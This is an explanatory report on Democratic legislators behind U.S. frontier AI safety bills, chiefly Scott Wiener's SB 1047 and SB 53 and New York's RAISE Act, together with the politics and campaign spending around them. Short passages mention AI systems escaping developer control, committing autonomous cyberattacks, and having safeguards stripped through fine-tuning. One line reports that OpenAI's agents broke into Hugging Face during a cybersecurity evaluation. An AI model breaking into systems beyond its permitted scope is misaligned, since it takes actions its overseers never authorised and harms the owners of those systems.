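# Democratic Legislators Who Championed Frontier AI Safety Bills

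## What frontier AI safety bills are and who fights over them

A frontier AI safety bill puts legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or very large economic damage. U.S. states have moved faster than Congress, and a small number of Democrats have led much of the work. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the milder SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, making it the first such law in the nation, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, led that state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months later. In Congress, the main Democrats involved are Senator Richard Blumenthal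 of Connecticut and Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

### Which models and which harms

"Frontier" has no fixed technical meaning, so legislators usually define it by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. California uses the same 10^26 figure but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of SB 53. New York later adopted a revenue test for large developers too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A computing threshold covers a powerful model regardless of who trains it,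 but it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. A revenue threshold exempts startups and universities, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists three routes to such an incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lost jobs, biased hiring software, deepfakes and the electricity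 bills of people who live near data centers, which are the harms that many voters and most unions bring up first.

### What the bills require

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 requires a large developer to write one, post it on its website and comply with it. A plan might commit the company to withhold any model that gives a novice working instructions for making a nerve agent. To check, the company would have chemists try to extract those instructions before release. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener's July 2025 rewrite of SB 53 required the plans to describe testing procedures and mitigations. The developer still chooses which tests to run and what counts as passing.

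In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. An auditor might ask for the records of the nerve-agent tests and discover that half of them never took place. Developers resist audits more than they resist publishing, and MultiState notes that the final New York law omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

Developers have to notify the state after a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists that example among the triggers in the original bill, along with a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White call this difference a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York report is brief. IRMI's account of the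 law lists the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report covers internal use because companies run new models in-house before the public sees them.

Whistleblower protection covers, for example, an engineer who learns that managers ignored a failed test and reports it to a regulator. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

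Liability makes the developer pay after harm occurs. If a model helped hackers black out a city, a state attorney general could sue the developer. New York's act leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives victims no right to sue under it.

Under licensing, a company would need an agency's permission before it trained or released a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme in 2023. A shutdown requirement obliges a developer to be able to switch off every copy of a model under its control, for example if one starts attacking other computers. SB 1047 contained such a requirement. The California and New York laws rely mostly on disclosure and include neither licensing nor a shutdown requirement.

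### Governors, the Senate and preemption

After a bill passes both houses of the California legislature, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned, but cannot edit its policy text. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but last did so in 1979. In practice, a veto ends a bill's chances for the year, so a sponsor who wants a signature has to settle terms before the final vote. As a result, amendments can come very late. The California State Assembly's September 2025 committee analysis of SB 53 warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were published at the end of the previous week.

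In New York, the hard bargaining over a bill can come after the legislature passes it. Legislators pass most bills by June and deliver them to the governor over the following months. The governor can then agree to sign a bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, and the chapter amendment became law on March 27, 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's official text, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

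Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can hold them up. Certain budget bills are exempt, but a safety law for AI developers would be hard to fit into one. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. A majority with fewer than 60 Senate seats still needs votes from the other party, and President Donald Trump can veto what passes.

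Preemption is the power of a higher level of government to override the rules of a lower one. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law, so Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, forbid states from exceeding its standard, or bar state rules without replacing them. States can also preempt city rules. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* notes that SB 53 blocks local rules on frontier developers adopted after January 1, 2025.

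Federal preemption could undo state AI safety laws. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such provision from a budget bill. A year later, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise still told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any Republican bill. Lieu described bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a trade in which Congress passes real duties and the states give up their own laws. The White House has also pressured state legislators directly. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused and won a seat in the state senate.

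### The tech wing and the labor wing

Democratic sponsors have to keep the support of both colleagues who are close to the technology industry and colleagues who are close to unions. The tech wing wants light duties, protection for startups and, above all, one set of national rules instead of fifty state ones. The Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists two of the industry's trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave tentative support to an amended SB 1047, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

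Unions have mostly wanted AI laws that require notice before automation eliminates jobs, limit surveillance and firing by algorithm, and keep a human operator in autonomous trucks. Newsom vetoed bills requiring those operators in 2023 and 2024. Frontier safety bills, which address weapons and runaway models, do little for truck drivers. Whistleblower protection is the easiest issue for unions and safety advocates to agree on, because it is a workplace right as well as a safety measure. Organized tech workers have started to argue for both workplace rights and AI safety. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent money in the 2026 elections to support stronger AI rules.

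At least until the summer of 2026, a politician could champion AI safety without offending many voters, but stood to gain few votes by it. Rogelberg cites a March NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

### Two spending networks

The fight has had dedicated campaign money since August 2025, when the super PAC Leading the Future launched. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to campaign filings reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president,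 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. NOTUS also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors.

The network funds Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed, which tracks the filings, describes the design as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that an online ad from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while an ad from the network's Republican side promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

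Public First, the rival network, followed within months. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. Carson also heads the parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors. Anthropic disclosed that it gave the nonprofit $20 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. That condition probably matters less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on public education and more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

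The two networks' policy positions are closer than their spending suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a national framework and denied that it opposes state laws, pointing to its support for the final, softened RAISE Act. Carson defends state laws but accepts preemption if Congress passes a comprehensive federal system. The networks disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether states may act before Congress does.

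Estimates of the groups' money vary because some count what they raised and others what they spent on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in fundraising by April 2026. Public First Action put its own fundraising total at $80 million by the end of June. Spending on candidates was far lower. Rogelberg reports that it had passed $50 million by late June, with about $22 million from industry-backed groups and nearly $28 million from pro-safety groups. Pro-safety groups were the bigger spenders by then, largely because both networks had spent heavily on Bores's primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

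After the election, Stan put AI groups' total spending for the cycle at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Adding the primary and general-election figures in PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) gives roughly $4 billion in outside spending on the 2026 congressional races, so AI groups supplied about 2 percent.

They also pulled back after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The most it spent on a competitive race was for a Republican in South Carolina's Senate contest, who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that Public First had a better result in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican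 incumbent Gabe Evans and the Democrat Manny Rutinel won the seat.

It is still unclear how much this spending affects elections. Twenty-five of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed by early July won their primaries, but AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway, and the autumn losses came in a strong year for Democrats. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect to become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry. Public First signals to bill sponsors that they can count on help. If Kovacevich is right, an important effect of the spending is on legislators who have not yet introduced a bill, and election results cannot measure it.

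### The break-in and the resignation

The stakes rose in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon's criticism was awkward for the pro-safety side of the spending fight because Anthropic was its best-known corporate donor. That month McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly.

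| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley propose licensing for advanced AI |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026 |
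| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment that rewrites it |
| June 23, 2026 | Bores loses the Democratic primary in Manhattan |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress |
| December 2026 | SB 53 is in force; the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

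## Scott Wiener and SB 1047

Scott Wiener had spent more than a decade in San Francisco politics, much of it on housing, before he wrote a bill about AI. He grew up in rural New Jersey, studied at Duke and Harvard Law School, and moved to San Francisco in 1997, as the dot-com boom began. He worked in private practice for some years, then joined the city attorney's office. In 2010 he won a seat on the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's city council, for a district centered on the Castro, the city's best-known gay neighborhood. An adviser, Todd David, told Mother Jones that Wiener knocked on every door in the district two or three times.

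Wiener was a moderate by San Francisco's standards, though he would be considered well to the left in most of the country. He supported clearing tent encampments and took a relaxed view of young companies such as Uber and Airbnb, and donors from real estate and technology began to back him. In 2016 he beat a more progressive supervisor for a seat in the state Senate. His district covers the whole city and some towns to its south, with about a million people.

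### Housing, net neutrality and a term limit

Wiener's best-known early bill, SB 827, would have overridden city zoning to allow taller apartment buildings near public transit. It died at its first committee hearing in 2018, where several Democrats voted against it, KQED reported that year. A milder version stalled on the Senate floor. In 2025 he tried again with SB 79, which cleared four of its six committees by one vote each and won its final Senate vote by one. To pass it, he exempted counties with few transit stops and shrank the affected zones in small cities. He told Mother Jones that he compromises when it doesn't harm the policy, and sometimes when it harms it a little.

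Nancy Skinner, then a state senator from Berkeley, recalled that although SB 827 was defeated, the uproar over it distracted opponents and let her pass lower-profile housing bills.

His other big fight of 2018 was over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Under President Trump, the Federal Communications Commission had repealed the federal rule, and Wiener wrote a California law to replace it. Throughout the AI debate, he repeated the lesson he drew from this, that California can regulate technology when Congress fails to.

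California limits legislators to 12 years in office, and by 2018 Wiener was citing the limit as a reason to move fast. In 2025 he told Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Spotlight* that legislators can make change "if you're willing to break glass." He also reintroduces bills after a veto. When Newsom vetoed his bill to regulate pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in the prescription drug market, he had a new version moving through the legislature the next year.

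The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, ranked Wiener the most effective member of the California Senate in 2023 and 2024. Of the 39 bills he introduced, 21 became law, and the center counted seven as substantive and significant, four times the average for a majority-party senator. The score measures laws passed, and his critics say those laws have done little. Aaron Peskin, a former supervisor who often opposed him, told Mother Jones that Wiener's housing laws had not produced the homes he promised. Wiener disputes this but concedes that SB 79 will take years to show results.

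### Dinners, salons and an outline

Wiener said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, that he came to AI safety through people he knew (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Startup founders and employees of AI laboratories, whom he respected, asked him to talk about it, and he went to a series of dinners and salons with them. They were excited about what they were building but worried that the public was relying on the laboratories' non-binding promises. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said the work had begun about a year and a half earlier, in early 2023.

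In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294, as an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do and has no legal effect. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described a plan under which developers of the largest models would test them for dangerous abilities and tell the state how they would respond to warning signs. The outline also proposed strong liability, identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and a public computing cluster named CalCompute. Wiener justified the early start by pointing to social media, which in his view society had adopted without first checking the risks.

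Wiener meant the outline to draw comments, and he says he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives he expected to dislike it. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the response was so quiet "you could hear a pin drop." He then sent a draft of the full bill to several people who later opposed it, and some of them called it reasonable. He would not name them, so the account rests on his word.

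An interview from the time supports part of this account. Two weeks after introducing SB 1047 in February 2024, Wiener told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that he had expected people to yell at him, but nobody had. More people seemed angry about his bill to put speed limiters in new cars. He was pleasantly surprised by the accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible with little regulation. He also called his talks with OpenAI helpful. He later said the quiet lasted about three months, until several large accelerationist accounts on X attacked the bill.

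### What SB 1047 required

The largest laboratories had promised, first to the White House and later at a summit in Seoul, to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. SB 1047 would have made this testing a legal duty. *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June 2024.

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning was itself very large.

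Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. For example, a developer might commit to testing whether the model could plan an attack on a power grid, and to halting training if it could.

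The bill required a developer to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place, before releasing it. It defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed autonomously; or other harms of comparable severity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the bill barred the company from releasing the model, even if it disclosed the risk.

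After a model's release, the bill required the company to report safety incidents within 72 hours, certify its compliance each year and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

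The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, a court could also order the company to shut it down or delete it.

Wiener left out licensing, although some advocacy groups had pressed him to include it. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he told a town hall that he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

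### How the bill changed

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024. The spring changes responded to concerns from startups and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The bill originally relied on computing power alone, so Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold to keep it from covering smaller companies as computing got cheaper. He also promised to clarify that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they possessed.

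In June the Assembly privacy committee tightened the bill. The bill had let a developer escape most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company could not know what a model would be able to do before training it. The committee resolved this by removing the exemption, which put every covered model under the full rules. It also made audits mandatory and replaced a vague instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition.

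Wiener made the largest concessions in August, and Anthropic had requested many of them. Its July letter had said it could not support the bill as written, and Wiener was openly receptive. He told Frazier that he was not committed to the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received companies' reports. The August amendments also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, the state could still act early, but only against an imminent threat to public safety.

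CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, from which most of this comparison comes.

| Provision | June and July versions | Version sent to Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | The board, within an existing agency |
| Developer's compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general |
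| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company takes on the duties above a computing threshold | It must also have spent at least $10 million |
| CalCompute | A public computing cluster | A plan for one, if the legislature funds it |

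Most of these changes weakened the bill, although the audits would have started two years sooner. Wiener told KQED, in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024), that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor while the state had a large budget deficit. A new office and a state-owned cluster would both have cost money. But shrinking CalCompute gave opponents a new complaint. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight industry and policy groups objected that the part of the bill most useful to researchers had become a feasibility study.

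### Supporters and opponents

Three organizations backed the bill from its introduction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth group. Economic Security California campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, was most enthusiastic about CalCompute.

In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office published endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton wanted a law "with real teeth." The office also found supporters in national security, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center. Elon Musk endorsed the bill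 in August. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other, but that the endorsement fit Musk's long history of advocating AI safety.

After Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. Anthropic valued the public disclosure and the pressure to invest in reducing risk, but still worried about overly broad enforcement.

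OpenAI came out against the bill in late August, despite the earlier talks. Google, Meta and partners at Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters in July to defend the bill, but Tan said afterward that he still opposed it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) also lists Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, among the opponents, so not all of them were large companies protecting their own products. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had once worked at Google, wrote that the bill would harm small developers. She later joined the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing the bill.

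Opposition from his own party probably hurt Wiener most. Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on August 7. Wiener replied four days later that the letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. On August 15, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The eight were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley.

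Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, did not sign. In her own statement, she called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed and, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), "more harmful than helpful." Pelosi represented San Francisco, so she and Wiener shared most of their voters. London Breed, the city's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener's, also asked for more work before any legislation moved forward.

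### The dispute over open models

The opponents' best argument was that the bill would discourage open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot control what others do with them. Lofgren (2024) argued that if companies were held responsible for later misuse, they would stop publishing, and the startups and researchers who build on free models would lose access to them. She cited a federal report from that July that advised against restricting open models for the time being. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, added that closed models are harder for outsiders to study, so the bill could make AI less safe.

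Wiener replied that he had already fixed this. A developer did not have to shut down copies of its model that had left its possession, and a company that heavily fine-tuned a model became responsible for the result. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he told Lofgren that she had described the shutdown rule incorrectly.

He was right about the shutdown rule, but that answered only part of the objection. The original developer still had to guard against what others might do with lightly modified copies, which can behave very differently from the original. The Assembly committee's staff illustrated this with leaked figures for GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but suggested in its own guidance that fine-tuning on about 200,000, or one for every 65 million used in training, could start to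 change its behavior. The June bill kept the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the training threshold. The staff doubted that any company could guarantee a model's safety across such a range. The later $10 million threshold protected small companies that modified models, but it did little for the company that had published the original.

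The same numbers also support Wiener's case. If a few hours of cheap training can remove the safeguards from a model that can help build a weapon, publishing its weights is dangerous, and exempting open models would leave a large gap. The bill would have made it riskier to publish the most capable models. How much that mattered depended on how soon such models would become dangerous, which the two sides disagreed about in 2024.

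A related objection was that the state should punish harmful uses rather than regulate the models themselves. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the focus on development the bill's fundamental problem. Ari Kagan of Economic Security's national arm had answered this objection at Wiener's town hall, arguing that building a biological weapon is already illegal and that another law will not deter a terrorist group willing to build one. Wiener said he favored both kinds of rule, and pointed out that some companies that wanted him to regulate uses were also fighting the bills that did.

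### Startups, evidence and liability

Wiener answered worries about startups by pointing out that the bill imposed no duties on companies that could not spend $100 million on training. Li and other critics were mostly concerned that the bill might hurt startups indirectly, by cutting off their access to open models that only large companies can afford to train. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few companies covered by the law would learn to shape it in their favor. Wiener thought this fear was odd because Google and Meta were trying to defeat the bill.

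Lofgren's deeper complaint was that the science was not ready. Nobody had standardized tests that could show whether a model might cause a catastrophe, so the bill would enforce guidance that did not yet exist. She would have started with visible problems such as deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never act. The legislature was also considering separate bills on deepfakes, discrimination and election misinformation, many of which he supported. That was a fair answer about the legislature's priorities but a weaker one about the tests, because a company facing a large penalty would want to know in advance what would satisfy the law.

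Both sides exaggerated on liability. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Request for Veto* (2024) of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability," although liability under the bill depended on unreasonable risk and reasonable safeguards. Wiener told Frazier that people at Andreessen Horowitz were telling developers the bill would send them to prison, and he called the claim absolutely false. It had some basis, because the bill required a certification under penalty of perjury until the August amendments removed that provision. Lying in the certification would have been a crime, though an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been.

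Wiener also argued that developers already faced much broader liability than his bill would create. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that state law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a victim could sue a careless developer without SB 1047. The bill mainly added duties that applied before anyone was hurt, which the attorney general would enforce.

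### Who should make the rules

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, so their view that the state should defer to Congress on AI had some credibility. They argued that AI raised national and international questions, including competition with China. They also doubted that a state law could keep dangerous open models out of California, since anyone could download them from elsewhere. They preferred to stop biological weapons through federal controls on the physical materials and equipment.

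Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law, but he did not expect it to act. He liked to say that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. A federal law could override California's, but more than two years later, the frontier safety laws in the United States are all still state laws.

OpenAI warned that companies would leave California. Wiener called this a tired argument and noted that the bill applied to any covered developer that did business in the state, wherever its offices were. Opponents had made similar predictions about California's 2018 privacy law, but the industry stayed. Lofgren had also raised the possibility that companies would stay but withhold their models from Californians. Meta had just declined to release some models in Europe because of the rules there. In his reply to Lofgren,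 Wiener addressed relocation but did not mention the European case.

### Votes, polls and lost supporters

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, before most of the public fight. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Wiener's office reported that vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while FastDemocracy records the final count as 30 to 9. Opposition had grown, but the bill still passed easily. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, to whom Lofgren and Eshoo had addressed their August 19 letter, voted for it.

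Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Lofgren praised the decision in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Wiener later told Capitol Weekly that he had always expected the bill to be a very hard sell with Newsom, and that the veto of his pharmacy bill upset him more.

Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that polls showed nearly 80 percent support for the bill statewide, and higher support among technology workers. He said supporters and opponents had conducted some of the polling jointly, which would make slanted questions less likely. Frazier was unimpressed, and compared AI polls to asking people whether quasars will end the world, which sounds scary but which nobody knows the answer to.

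The objection is a good one because few voters had read SB 1047, and a short description of safety tests for powerful AI is easy to agree with. Such a poll can show that a bill will not anger the public, but not that anyone will vote for the sponsor because of it. The survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues suggests that few would. Wiener conceded that AI mattered less to his constituents than housing or health care did.

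Wiener knew many of the people who cared most about the bill. He called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said it had lost him some supporters. He did not say who they were, how many there were, or whether they had been donors. But the technology industry had helped fund his rise, and some of its best-known investors now opposed him. Breed's letter also strained an old political alliance. Wiener felt that people on both sides had projected their hopes and fears onto the bill, and so described a much broader bill than the one he had written.

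### Why he did it

Wiener's own explanation begins with his constituents. He represents the city where many leading AI companies are based, and he says their employees have stopped him on the street to thank him. This explains how he heard about the problem before most legislators did, but not which side he took. Many of the bill's fiercest opponents worked in the same city and had more money to spend, so if he had simply followed his district's most powerful industry, he would have dropped the bill by June.

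Wiener's temperament and working habits explain more. He told Mother Jones that he looks for issues that others are neglecting, and in 2023 hardly any state legislator was working on catastrophic risks from AI. Congress had left a gap, as it had on net neutrality, and he had limited time left in the state Senate. His housing record also suggested that he would keep going after a defeat. But he told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he had expected SB 1047 to be an ordinary technology bill, with some opposition and some negotiation.

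Ambition is a weaker explanation. Wiener had long said that he would run for Pelosi's seat when she left it, and a nationally famous bill might have helped him win. In August 2024 Politico linked Pelosi's opposition to the bill with a possible race between Wiener and her daughter Christine, but Pelosi denied any connection. But the bill also put Wiener at odds with Pelosi, the mayor and a group of wealthy donors. If he had been thinking mainly about the seat, he would have had good reason to settle for a much smaller bill that summer.

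Critics said the AI safety movement and its funders had steered Wiener. When Frazier raised accusations of "cloak and dagger" meetings and of listening to only one side, Wiener dismissed them as conspiracy thinking. Safety advocates did shape the bill. His office consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, wanted companies to watch for early warning signs of dangerous abilities and react to them. SB 294 was built around that idea. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm backed SB 1047 from its first day.

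The evidence that they controlled him is much weaker. He published the outline months before the bill and asked likely opponents for comments. He refused the licensing rules that some advocates wanted, and in August he gave up the new state office and much of the power to sue early because Anthropic and others objected. Outside groups supply ideas and draft language for many bills. Wiener's most famous housing bill began the same way, when the housing activist Brian Hanlon brought him and Skinner a proposal for taller buildings near transit. Skinner was busy with something else, and Wiener agreed to take it.

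## SB 53 and the bargain with Governor Newsom

Wiener said Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 was the longest he had ever seen. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

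### The veto message

Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's size threshold. He argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. That could happen, since a small model trained on biological data might be more useful to someone making a pathogen than a large chatbot, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The California Legislature later conceded the point in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

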